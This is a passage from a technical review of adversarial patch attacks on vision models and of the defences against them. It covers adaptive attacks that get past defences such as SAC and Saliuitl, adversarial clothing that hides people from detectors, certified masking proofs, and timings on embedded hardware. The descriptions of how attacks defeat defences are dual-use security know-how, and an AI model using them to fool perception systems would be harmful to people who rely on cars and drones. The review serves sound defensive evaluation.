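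The attacker also has the easier task. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Gradient masking

An optimisation program improves a patch by following the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the attacker's score. Gradient masking means that a defence has no useful gradients for this purpose. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design inevitably has this effect. Some of these defences contain steps with no gradient or a wrong one. Others make random choices, so the gradient differs on every run. Still others pass the image through so many steps that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

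Patch defences contain many steps that have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence masks every pixel whose "heat" is above 0.5, and the attacker's patch has a heat of 0.8. Lowering the heat to 0.79 leaves the mask unchanged, so the gradient through this step is zero, and the attacker's optimiser can't use it to find that a heat of 0.49 would leave the patch unmasked. The attack fails, but a patch that beats the defence may still exist.

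Attackers can get around this by running the defence as it is and using a smooth approximation of it only to calculate gradients. If the defence is random, they can average over many runs, much as expectation over transformation averages over viewing conditions. Athalye and colleagues used such techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers had argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. All nine defended against faint noise, so the proportion can't be applied to patch defences, but the mechanism is the same.

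The paper also lists signs that a test may be flawed, such as an attack that ignores gradients doing better than one that uses them, or random guessing finding successes that the optimisation missed. Giving the attacker more freedom should make the attack stronger, and with unlimited freedom it should always succeed. A tester could check this for a hiding attack by letting the patch cover the whole person. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the test.

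Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating these checks as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and warn that some cases of gradient obfuscation show none of the usual signs.

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past SAC easily but hardly affected PAD. The team argues that PAD's gradients are difficult to optimise because it uses the complex SAM model and relies on semantic differences. DIFFender, which locates and repairs patches with a diffusion model, held up better than NutNet, and the team credits the randomness of diffusion. Both explanations describe gradient masking, which is a weak reason to trust PAD and DIFFender, so it is worth trying a better attack on them.

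Their explanation for Jedi is more reassuring. Jedi looks for high entropy, and lowering a patch's entropy also weakens it. Similarly, Zmask looks for unusually strong responses inside the victim model, and reducing those responses also weakens the patch. If a patch needs the property that the defence detects, better optimisation won't help the attacker much. LGS, which responds to sharp changes in brightness, lacks this advantage, and the benchmark's attackers got past it by making their patches smoother.

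### Saliuitl's test of itself

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg tested Saliuitl against an attacker with complete knowledge of it. Saliuitl repairs an image only if its small detection network gives the image a high enough attack score, so the attacker tries to keep that score low. The attacker's program looks for the patch p that maximises the average of

(1 − γ) · log Pr(h(A(x, p)) ∈ t(x)) − γ · D(A(x, p))

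where t(x) is the set of outputs the attacker would accept and D the attack score. The weight γ runs from 0, where the attacker ignores the defence, to 0.95, where evading detection is nearly all that counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term. That would reward the attacker for being caught, whereas the text describes a penalty.)

Byrd Victorica and colleagues made five patches for each of seven weights on evasion and tested them on INRIA. Increasing the weight lowered Saliuitl's detection accuracy and recovery rate, but the patches also fooled the object detector much less often. The team concludes that Saliuitl is robust to adaptive attacks. *SpaNN*, which introduced the detection method, reports the same trade-off. This is probably because a patch needs strong responses in the early layers to work, and the patch-detection network measures those responses.

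This test is better than most in one respect. The attacker optimises against the actual detection network, whereas earlier studies only penalised the image features that a defence uses. The result still calls for caution, because the attack targets the detection stage but not the repair stage, and uses single patches, one dataset and one victim model. The team also made the adaptive patches with the method of Thys and colleagues, which had supplied the detection network's training examples, so the attacker started from a kind of patch that the network had been trained on. Finally, the steps that count active cells and clusters have no useful gradient, so the strength of the attack depends on how well the attacker approximates them.

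A less effective patch can also leave the attacker better off, because the attacker cares about how many images stay wrong after the defence has run. Suppose a normal patch fools the detector on 60 of 100 images and the defence repairs 40 of them, leaving 20 wrong. If an evasive patch fools the detector on only 30 images but the defence repairs just 6, 24 stay wrong. Byrd Victorica and colleagues plot effectiveness and recovery rate as separate curves, and the robustness of Saliuitl depends on both together.

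The same patches also lowered the recovery rates of most other defences in the comparison, including PAD and NutNet. The attacker had used no knowledge of these defences, so knowing one defence can evidently help an attacker against others.

### APEX and "partial robustness"

The APEX paper also considers an attacker who has the defence's code. This attacker optimises patches for 500 rounds with the standard loss of Thys and colleagues and with three modified versions. The first adds a penalty for every box the detector reports with enough confidence, because APEX searches for patches only inside such boxes. The second penalises statistical differences between the patch's colours and those around it, to reduce the patch's heat in the blur heatmap. The third combines both penalties.

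Wang and colleagues found that APEX still located these patches and restored average precision to slightly below the level it reached with ordinary patches. They call this "partial robustness" and explain that such penalties can weaken a patch's statistical traces but not remove them. They also report that a round took 18 seconds with the standard loss and up to 50 with the modified ones, so 500 rounds took up to about seven hours instead of two and a half, a delay that would not deter a determined attacker.

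The test is weaker than Saliuitl's because its three losses only penalise chosen features of the image, and none runs the complete defence during optimisation. The colour penalty compares only means and standard deviations, but the mutual information in the blur heatmap also depends on how the pixels are arranged. For example, horizontal and vertical stripes of the same width have the same mean and standard deviation but different layouts. A patch could therefore satisfy the penalty perfectly and still stand out in the heatmap. The box penalty is a count, which stays constant under small changes and so provides little guidance for the optimisation. The paper mentions a way to disturb the boundary heatmap, but none of its three loss formulas includes a term for this, and nothing in the test targets SAM.

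"Partial" therefore seems the right word. The experiment shows that some simple adjustments don't get past APEX, but not how APEX would fare against someone who spent a few weeks trying to break it.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues tried hard to defeat nine other defences. Other teams had designed eight of them, so those results are more informative than tests by a defence's own designers. Two members of Zhang's team had helped to develop the ninth, an adversarially trained model. Holding up a board larger than one's body would look odd, so the team put the adversarial pattern on clothing. They optimised it on a three-dimensional model of a person seen from many angles, then printed it on cloth and had a shirt and trousers made.

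In digital tests on Faster R-CNN, average precision was 88.5% for people in randomly patterned clothes and 0.03% for people in adversarial ones, so unusual clothing alone doesn't explain the effect. Average precision for people in adversarial clothes stayed at or below 6% with each of the nine defences. The pattern made for the undefended detector achieved this against seven of them, but the team had to optimise the pattern against the defended detector for the other two, FNC and adversarial training.

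The team then optimised one pattern jointly against the undefended detector, the FNC version and the adversarially trained version. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if no box matching the person had a confidence above 0.5. The table compares these clothes with a set made for the undefended detector alone. IDBD is a filter based on entropy and gradients, APE finds and clips unusual features, and UDF adds a trained frame to the image.

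| Defence | Success rate, clothes made for the undefended detector | Success rate, clothes made for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| APE | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |

The table helps to separate the effects of pattern size and attacker adaptation. SAC, NAPGuard, FNC and APE gave almost no protection even against clothes that weren't designed to defeat them, probably because a pattern that covers the whole body is very different from the patches they were built for. LGS, IDBD and adversarial training seemed to work well until the attacker adapted. Optimising against just two other defences was enough to undermine LGS and IDBD, so keeping the choice of defence secret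 would have helped little.

Adversarial training did best of the nine defences, even though the developers had trained the model on faint noise, not on patches or clothes. Jedi did well in the digital test but came only fifth in the physical one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to unrealistic computer rendering of the clothes.

The physical test was small. Its success rates are all consistent with a total of 128 frames, many of which must have looked alike. Defences did better when the person stood side-on, with less of the pattern in view. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. The attack's success rate fell with distance against most defences but stayed above 20% throughout.

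Clothes are arguably outside the limits these defences were designed for. APEX's threat model, for instance, excludes patches that completely hide the object. An attacker has no reason to respect that limit, but the result doesn't rule out a defence that withstands adaptive patches of ordinary size. The study also didn't include Saliuitl, SaliSAM, PAD, NutNet or APEX, so the evidence for their resistance still comes mostly from tests by their designers and from the adaptive attacks in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

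### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proves that, on certain images, no patch up to a stated size can change a defended image classifier's answer, whatever the attacker knows. The method covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's answers, without trying to locate the patch. It works with any classifier.

The masks have to satisfy one condition. For every position the patch could take, at least one mask in the set M must cover it completely. Trying every possible mask position would take far too long, so the method uses larger masks at wider intervals. Along one side of the image, masks of width m that start every s pixels cover any patch of width p as long as

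m ≥ p + s − 1.

For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the area), with six mask positions per side, the paper's formula gives an interval of 33 pixels and a mask width of 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch covering pixels 40 to 71 fits inside the mask covering pixels 33 to 96. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

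In the first round, the method applies each mask separately and runs the classifier on the 36 masked copies. If all the labels match, it returns that label. They usually match on a clean photograph of a dog, because the dog is still recognisable with 8% of the picture missing. On an attacked image, the classifier may return "cat" when the mask misses the patch and "dog" when the mask covers it.

The method then checks each mask whose answer differs from the majority. It keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in M in turn as a second mask, and runs the classifier each time. If all these answers agree, it returns the minority answer, since the first mask has probably removed the patch. If they disagree, it discards the answer and moves on to the next minority mask. If every minority answer is discarded, it returns the majority answer.

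### The theorem and its proof

Write x∖m for the image x with the area of mask m blanked out, h for the classifier and y for the correct label. The theorem has two conditions. M must contain a covering mask for every permitted patch, and the classifier must be right about the clean image under every pair of masks:

h(x∖m∖m′) = y for all m and m′ in M.

Double masking then returns y for every image x′ that an attacker can make from x with a permitted patch.

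The proof relies on a mask m* that covers the patch. The attacked image differs from the clean one only inside the patch, so applying m* to both makes them identical (x′∖m* = x∖m*). By the second condition, the classifier correctly labels this masked image, both with m* alone (using m* as both masks of the pair) and with any other mask added. The method can return an answer in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong answer.

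If it returns an answer that every copy in the first round gave, that answer is y, because the copy with m* was in that round and gave y.

Suppose instead that the defence returns a minority answer because every copy with a second mask added to some first mask m gave that answer. One of the second masks was m*, which removed the patch, so the copy with both m and m* gave y. The returned answer is therefore y.

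The remaining case is the majority answer, which the method returns only when no minority answer passes the test with second masks. If the majority were wrong, the correct answer y from m* would be in the minority, and the method would test it. Every copy in that test would be a clean image under two masks, and every answer would be y. The method would then return y before reaching the majority answer, which is a contradiction.

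This proof doesn't depend on the patch's colours or on what the attacker knows. It also doesn't depend on an attack having failed, so gradient masking is irrelevant.

### Certificates and their cost

To certify an image, a tester takes the clean version with its correct label and checks the second condition for every pair of masks. The order within a pair makes no difference, so 36 masks give 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations: 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks. If any combination gives a wrong answer, the image can't be certified. An attack on that image may still fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

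*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images that get a certificate. This share is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer to certify 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The best earlier method had certified 26.0%. The model's accuracy on clean images was 83.9% with the defence and 84.8% without it.

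The share depends heavily on the task and the size of the patch. With only ten object classes, it was 96.4% for the same 2% patch. On ImageNet, it fell to 46.1% for a 64-by-64-pixel patch and to 20.5% for a 112-by-112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the picture.

The tester checks the 666 combinations once, in advance. A device in operation runs the classifier 36 times on each image, plus another 36 times for each minority answer it has to examine. In the worst case this is 1,296 runs, so an attacker who can't change the answer might still be able to delay it. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant with the same guarantee and a much lower worst case, but it is less accurate on clean images.

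In their standard setting, the defence took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a camera at 30 frames per second takes 20 pictures. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. They suggest checking only some of the frames in a video, or running the masked copies in parallel on several graphics cards, which few drones could carry.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues got much worse results from PatchCleanser. In their ImageNet test with single patches, it recovered 59.5% of attacked images and lost 57.2% of clean predictions. Xiang and colleagues had measured a drop in clean accuracy of less than one percentage point with a similar model. The 59.5% and 57.2% figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, because together they imply that the method classified 59.5% of the attacked images correctly but only 42.8% of the same images without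 a patch. A difference in set-up or scoring seems a more likely explanation than the patch helping the defence.

### Later certified classifiers

*PatchCURE* (2023) tries to improve the balance between robustness, clean accuracy and speed. It lets the masks cover part of an intermediate feature map instead of part of the image, so the early layers of the network run only once and only the later layers run again for each mask. Each unit in the early layers must depend on only a small area of the image, or the patch would already have affected the whole map. The same restriction kept earlier certified classifiers inaccurate. The best reached about 55% accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

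*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to classifiers that report several labels for one image, such as "car", "bicycle" and "person". This is closer to what a vehicle needs, although the labels still don't include positions. *PatchDEMUX* uses double masking and describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified defences for single labels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still quotes the 62.1% figure. It is a reasonable reference point for a 2% patch, but it comes from a 2021 model, and a classifier that handles masked images better would get more certificates from the same theorem.

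Some certified methods give a weaker guarantee that holds for more images. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, guarantees only that an attack will raise an alarm. Xiang and colleagues used it to certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. However, an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose and leave the system without an answer, which is unacceptable in a driverless car.

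### ObjectSeeker and certified detection

A detector returns many boxes, so masked copies of an image can't be checked for agreement on a single answer. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) uses simpler masks, each of which blanks out everything on one side of a vertical or horizontal line across the image. If the patch lies entirely on that side, the mask removes it, and the detector can look for objects in the rest of the image. The same lines work for patches of many sizes and shapes, so the masks don't depend on an estimate of the patch's size or shape.

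Suppose a pedestrian has a patch on the chest. Blanking the image below a horizontal line just above the patch leaves the head and shoulders visible, and blanking it above a line just below the patch leaves the legs. If the detector recognises the person in either copy, the person is back on the list. The patch is absent from both copies, so its design can't affect the result.

The certificate guarantees that no patch within the threat model can hide a particular object in a particular image from the defended detector, even if the attacker knows the defence. An object gets a certificate only if enough of it stays visible for the detector to find it in the relevant copies, wherever the attacker puts the patch. A large pedestrian in the foreground has a fair chance of getting one, but a car 15 pixels wide in a drone photograph has very little chance because a patch of ordinary size covers all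 of it.

ObjectSeeker certifies objects only against hiding attacks. It doesn't guarantee that an object gets the right class or that every reported box belongs to a real object. The false boxes are partly a side effect of the method. One pedestrian may appear as a whole person in one copy of the image, as a head and shoulders in another and as a pair of legs in a third, and each can produce a box. ObjectSeeker removes redundant boxes afterwards, but it has to be cautious, because an attacker could otherwise create a false box to get a real one deleted. In Saliuitl's comparison, ObjectSeeker's high recovery rate came with duplicate boxes and boxes around nothing.

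ObjectSeeker was also the only defence in that comparison whose recovery rate did not fall against the patches adapted to Saliuitl. It does less well than NutNet on ordinary patches. With one patch per person, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision for YOLOv3 of 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet. NutNet's score could fall a long way against an attacker who has studied it, whereas certified objects stay detectable. A designer has to choose between better average performance on known patches and a guarantee that covers only some of the objects.

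### Size, number and the single image

Every certificate assumes a maximum patch size. If a stop sign 75 cm across fills the picture that a classifier receives, a patch covering 2% of the picture is a sticker about 11 cm wide. The designer can allow for a larger patch, but this lowers certified accuracy. Setting the limit too low is more serious, because the guarantee doesn't hold if the patch is too big for any mask to hide. The adversarial clothes cover nearly the whole person, so a mask that hid them would also hide the person.

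Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering 1% of the picture, certified accuracy on a sample of 500 ImageNet images fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. With two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. Covering two patches also takes much more computation. With the same 36 masks, the first round needs more than 600 combinations and a certificate needs more than 60,000. Without these extra combinations, a second patch can get past the defence. In Saliuitl's ImageNet test, PatchCleanser's recovery rate dropped from 59.5% with one patch to 9.9% with two.

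A certificate also applies to a single image, and the tester needs a clean version of that image and its correct label to issue it. A car on the road has neither. Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee the result for individual images outside the test set. A certified accuracy of 62.1% therefore means that about 62% of similar images would be safe, but it doesn't show whether the car's current frame is one of them. If the road looks different from the test photographs, even the percentage may not hold.

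The theorem also assumes that pixels outside the patch are unchanged. A printed sticker nearly meets this condition. A bright phone screen may not, because it can cast light on nearby surfaces or make the camera lower its exposure, which changes pixels that no mask covers. Pulsed light and glare from a scratched lens can change most of the frame, so a mask that covered the affected area would blank out the scene.

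A certificate for the camera's model doesn't cover false LiDAR points, because they don't pass through the camera. Patch proofs are difficult to adapt to signs that carry instructions for vision-language models, because double masking depends on the answers agreeing exactly. That is reasonable for a model choosing between "stop" and "proceed", but much less so for one that answers in free text.

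## Measurements of speed, energy and accuracy on edge hardware

A camera at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the detector needs part of that time. Most recovery methods take far longer, even on powerful graphics cards. The few that come close to this limit either repair the image crudely or only flag the attack.

### Seconds per image on a workstation

Wang and colleagues timed APEX and five other defences on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The table gives the range of times over five detectors and three datasets, and the distance a car at 50 km/h covers in those times.

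| Defence | Seconds per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| LGS | 0.03–0.11 | 0.4–1.5 m |
| SAC | 0.09–0.28 | 1.3–3.9 m |
| ObjectSeeker | 1.67–4.53 | 23–63 m |
| Jedi | 1.98–3.35 | 28–47 m |
| PAD | 4.21–6.14 | 58–85 m |
| APEX | 6.94–9.21 | 96–128 m |

At its fastest, LGS leaves only 3 milliseconds of the time budget for the detector. APEX removed patches best in the team's tests but is also the slowest. In the seven seconds it takes to process one frame, the camera captures more than 200 others and a car at 50 km/h travels about 97 metres.

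Even without inpainting, APEX takes 3.62 to 5.98 seconds. Finding boxes uses about 1.0 GB of graphics memory, locating the patch uses 5.2 GB and inpainting uses 2.4 GB, for a total of about 8.6 GB. The largest version of the Jetson Orin Nano, a common computer for drones and robots, has 8 GB shared by its processor and graphics unit, so it could not hold all three stages at once.

Wang and colleagues cut the time per image on INRIA from 7.39 to 1.21 seconds by processing different images in parallel on eight A6000 cards. This raises throughput (the number of images finished per second) but doesn't reduce latency (the delay for one image). A planner would receive a repaired frame every 1.21 seconds, but each frame would be about seven seconds old.

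### Repair only after an alarm

Saliuitl saves time by repairing an image only if its attack check raises an alarm. Let t_c be the time for the victim model and the check, t_r the time for a repair, and a the share of frames that raise an alarm. Then

average delay = t_c + a · t_r

worst-case delay = t_c + t_r

The check adds fairly little computation because it uses a feature map that the victim model computes anyway. The amount of computation depends on the number of thresholds and not on the number of patches, an advantage that *SpaNN* also reports for its version of the check. When a cluster has more than 1,000 cells, the software measures distances within a random sample of 1,000.

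A repair takes much more computation. The pseudocode by Byrd Victorica and colleagues inpaints the image and runs the victim model again at every threshold, which can take 20 rounds.

If the model and the check together take 20 milliseconds and each of 20 repair rounds takes 50, a full repair takes one second. With an alarm on one frame in 1,000, the average delay is 21 milliseconds, which is within the budget, but the frame with the alarm takes 1.02 seconds. A patch on a pedestrian ahead would probably raise an alarm in frame after frame, slowing the car's output when speed matters most. An attacker could also slow the system down with a pattern that does not fool the model but triggers the repair.

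False alarms also limit how slow a repair can be. With a seven-second repair, the average delay stays under 33 milliseconds only if fewer than 0.5% of frames raise an alarm, even if the model and the check take no time.

*EdgeShield* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a much faster check. It runs only the first two convolutional layers of the classifier VGG-16, averages their output over all channels and takes the highest value in the resulting map. If this value exceeds a threshold, the device discards the image. The check needs no training on patches, because the team sets the threshold so that 95% of clean images score below it.

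The check took 1.08 milliseconds and used 0.28 joules per image on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, 9.48 milliseconds and 0.99 joules on an Intel desktop processor, and 25.83 milliseconds and 0.18 joules on an Apple M2. None of these is an embedded board, but the M2 result suggests that a small device could run the check within the frame budget.

The team reports an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of about 97.5%, but a detector with this score can still raise many false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it could find every patch and wrongly flag 5% of the clean images. At 30 frames per second, the device would then discard 5,400 clean frames an hour. If each false alarm instead started a seven-second repair, the average delay would rise by 350 milliseconds, ten times the whole delay budget.

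### PatchBlock

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery method for embedded devices, with measurements on the Jetson Orin and the smaller Jetson Orin Nano. The method runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the victim model.

PatchBlock moves a 50-pixel-wide window across the image to cut it into chunks, then estimates the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours, which measures how well the pixel values in one predict those in the other. For 1,000 chunks, comparing each with its eight neighbours takes 8,000 comparisons, while comparing each with every other chunk would take about a million. On a laptop, comparing only neighbours cut the time for this step from about 250 milliseconds to 60.

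An isolation forest then identifies unusual chunks. Each tree repeatedly splits a sample of the chunks into two groups, according to whether some attribute is above or below a cut-off value. An unusual chunk tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. The forest combines the results of many trees into an anomaly score.

An ordinary isolation forest chooses its cuts at random. PatchBlock looks for the cut v that best separates the values, using the score

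S(v) = |μ₁ − μ₂| · σ² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages below and above the cut, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances of the two groups, and σ² the variance of all the values together. Take the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. A cut between 1.2 and 3.0 scores about 96, and a cut between 1.0 and 1.1 scores 0.7, so the tree isolates the outlier immediately. To save time, the search skips values that are unlikely to give the best cut.

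PatchBlock treats the most unusual 1% of chunks in every image as parts of a patch, so it alters clean images too. (With this setting, the published pseudocode would select the top 99%, presumably by mistake.) The paper claims minimal loss of accuracy on clean images, but its tables contain no clean-image scores with PatchBlock running, so the lost prediction rate is unknown.

To suppress the selected chunks, PatchBlock uses singular value decomposition, which writes a chunk M as a sum of simple patterns:

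M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern is a column u multiplied by a row v, and its singular value σ gives its strength. PatchBlock keeps the strongest patterns, up to 85–90% of the chunk's information, and drops the rest. This preserves the chunk's broad structure and removes fine detail that the attack may need. However, a chunk of plain colour or straight vertical stripes is a single pattern, so this step would leave it unchanged.

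### Results on the Jetson boards

The team tested classification on ImageNet with the type of patch that Brown and colleagues introduced. The table gives accuracy on clean images, attacked images, and attacked images with PatchBlock. The times are for PatchBlock alone, on 224×224-pixel images for classification and 416×416-pixel images for person detection.

| Device | ResNet-50: clean / attacked / defended | Vision transformer: clean / attacked / defended | Time, 224×224 | Time, 416×416 |
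|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 78.55% / 3.05% / 66.00% | 83.95% / 0.05% / 78.10% | 0.32 s | 1.38 s |
| Jetson Orin | 79.60% / 3.00% / 67.95% | 84.35% / 0.05% / 78.10% | 0.20 s | 0.78 s |
| Laptop | 79.45% / 3.00% / 68.65% | 83.85% / 0.00% / 77.90% | 0.07 s | 0.33 s |

The defence restores most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the team lists 60% for Jujutsu, 59.6% for feature norm clipping and 53.86% for LGS with ResNet-50. The small differences between devices come from testing on different random samples of images. Under another patch attack, LAVAN, the defended transformer scored 83.20% on the Orin Nano but 72.85% on the Orin. This gap is too large to be due to chance and may be a printing error.

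For person detection with YOLOv4, PatchBlock raised average precision from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA, and from 17.07% to 100% on CASIA, a set of images of people walking. The scores were identical on all three devices. The INRIA scores match 2/14 and 13/14, and the lower CASIA score matches 7/41, so the tests may have included very few people. This is only a suspicion, because average precision isn't always a simple fraction, but it is a reason to rely more on the classification results.

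PatchBlock runs in parallel with the model, so the combined system can't run faster than the slower of the two. On the Orin Nano, ResNet-50 takes 0.072 seconds per image, or about 14 images per second, but PatchBlock takes 0.318 seconds, which limits the system to about three images per second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that running in parallel preserves throughput, but they don't report the frame rate of the whole system. They process two to four images at a time to reduce idle time. Batching also adds delay, because at 30 frames per second the first of four frames waits 100 milliseconds for the last.

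For person detection on the Orin Nano, the defence alone delays the output by 1.38 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. At the same processing time per pixel, a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels would take about seven seconds. The system could shrink the frame first, but distant pedestrians would then cover fewer pixels.

The energy figures come only from the laptop. A batch took 15.83 joules with PatchBlock, 48.87 with Jedi and 20.57 with ODDR, an earlier defence by much of the same team. If a batch contained four images, PatchBlock used about 4 joules per image. A Jetson board draws less power than the laptop but takes three to four times as long, so a drone designer would have to measure whether it uses more or less energy.

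The same comparison lists Jedi's running time as 1.13 seconds per image, apparently on the Orin Nano. Wang and colleagues measured 1.98 to 3.35 seconds on the A6000 workstation, which is far more powerful. Differences in image size and software probably explain the slower times, so running times from different papers can't be ranked reliably.

PatchBlock's resistance to attackers who know the defence is also unknown, because neither the preprint nor the published version reports an adaptive attack. In the preprint, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, while the published version mentions only the model's architecture and "other details".

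### High or low mutual information

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe patches as regions of unusually high mutual information, while Wang and colleagues write that mutual information drops sharply between a patch and its surroundings. These statements would be compatible if one team measured relationships inside the patch and the other measured them across its edge. PatchBlock's introduction does mention dependencies between colour channels, but its formula compares a chunk with its neighbours, as APEX's does. APEX's printed formula also gives more heat to high values, despite the accompanying explanation. The two programs therefore probably respond to the same thing.

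One reason is that the mutual information of two windows can't exceed the entropy of either:

I(A; B) ≤ min(H(A), H(B))

Image windows from a blank wall have low mutual information, however closely they are related, because their entropy is low, whereas a colourful patch has enough entropy to allow a high value.

The small-sample bias that may explain APEX's heatmap shifts the estimate in the same direction. Even in PatchBlock's 50-by-50-pixel windows, the formula gives about 4.6 bits for unrelated random noise. So Wang and colleagues may be right about the true relationship between a patch and its surroundings, while both programs mostly measure how varied the pixels are.

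To test whether the programs are measuring the variety of colours in each window, a tester could shuffle the pixels within each one. This would destroy any relationship between neighbouring windows but leave the colours in each window unchanged, so if patches still stood out, the programs would be measuring variety.

PatchBlock has one advantage here, because its isolation forest finds unusually low values as well as high ones. It might detect a plain grey patch in front of a hedge, but the singular value decomposition would then leave the grey area unchanged.

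### VisionGuard

Purification with a diffusion model takes even more computation, because the model has to run many times for each image. VisionGuard, from the GuardAI project, reduces both the number of runs and the size of the model. Diffusion models learn from images with known amounts of noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise, and α_t is a number that falls towards zero as the step t rises, so later steps contain more noise. A network predicts the noise in x_t. The standard method uses this prediction to go back in small steps, typically 1,000 of them.

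VisionGuard uses the predicted noise ε̂ to estimate the clean image x̂₀ directly, then mixes in only as much noise as belongs to a much earlier step s:

x_s = √α_s · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_s) · ε̂

It can therefore skip most of the steps and needs as few as 30. The project also made a faster version by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the noise predictions of a larger one. For small images, this cut the number of parameters from 35.75 million to 4.44 million.

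Pikoulis and colleagues report the following times on a Jetson Xavier NX. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and CelebA-HQ images are much larger photographs of faces. The accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10, and the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise faint noise.

| Version | Time, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Time, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
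| No defence | – | 93.84% | 0.00% | – |
| Standard diffusion | 4.698 s | 87.16% | 83.14% | 214.4 s |
| VisionGuard | 0.216 s | 89.83% | 82.38% | 7.57 s |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 0.137 s | 80.63% | 63.64% | 3.15 s |

The distilled version is 34 to 68 times as fast as standard diffusion. But it still takes four times the frame budget to process a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1/400 as many pixels as a 640-by-640 frame. On CelebA-HQ, it takes long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 44 metres. Distillation also lowered clean accuracy by 9 percentage points and accuracy under attack by 19.

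The attacks used faint noise rather than patches, as in VisionGuard's aerial tests. Under an adaptive attack on CelebA-HQ, accuracy was 55.73% with standard diffusion, 78.40% with VisionGuard and 74.31% with the distilled version. Even for noise, these figures need caution, because Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the improvement to VisionGuard's deterministic steps, which they say mask the gradients and make the attack's approximation ineffective.

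That explanation is a warning sign, as it was for PAD and DIFFender. A deterministic defence should, if anything, be easier to attack than a random one, since the attacker doesn't have to average over many runs. Calculating the exact gradient through all 30 steps would be a better test, though it would be slow and use a lot of memory. Until someone does this, the higher score may only reflect a weaker attack.

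### LightPure

LightPure, another GuardAI method, does not use diffusion. It protects a model that marks drivable areas and lane lines, and increases that model's parameter count by less than 0.5%. Pikoulis and colleagues report 17.03 frames per second, or about 59 milliseconds per frame, which is close to the budget.

The method looks for a repaired image X_r that minimises

½‖X_n − X_r‖² + λR(X_r) + γQ(X_r)

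where X_n is the attacked image. The first term keeps the result close to the attacked image. R uses a small neural network to restore details, and Q favours images that need few wavelet coefficients, which are numbers describing detail at different scales. LightPure repeats a fixed number of correction steps, including one that moves every wavelet coefficient towards zero by a threshold τ.

This design suits faint noise but not patches. With a τ of 0.05, a coefficient of 0.03 from faint noise becomes zero, while one of 0.80 from a high-contrast patch only falls to 0.75. The first term also penalises large changes to the attacked image, such as those needed to remove a patch. The project tested LightPure only against PGD noise, where it substantially improved the marking of drivable areas, and there is little reason to expect similar results with patches.

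### Adversarial training

A model that resists patches by itself adds no delay during operation. Adversarial training aims for this by choosing the model's parameters θ to minimise the harm from the worst patch that an optimisation program can find:

min_θ E[ max_p L(h_θ(A(x, p)), y) ]

L measures how far the model's output for the patched image is from the correct answer y. In each round, the training software searches for a patch p that increases L, then adjusts θ to reduce L on the patched image. If the search takes ten steps, a training round takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Savva and colleagues identify this extra computation as the main difficulty on large datasets. The trained model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

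However, the model deployed on the device is often a compressed copy. Quantisation to b bits rounds each parameter to one of 2^b levels, which is 256 levels at 8 bits and four at 2 bits. Developers can round the parameters after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the model can adjust to it.

### Patches on quantised models

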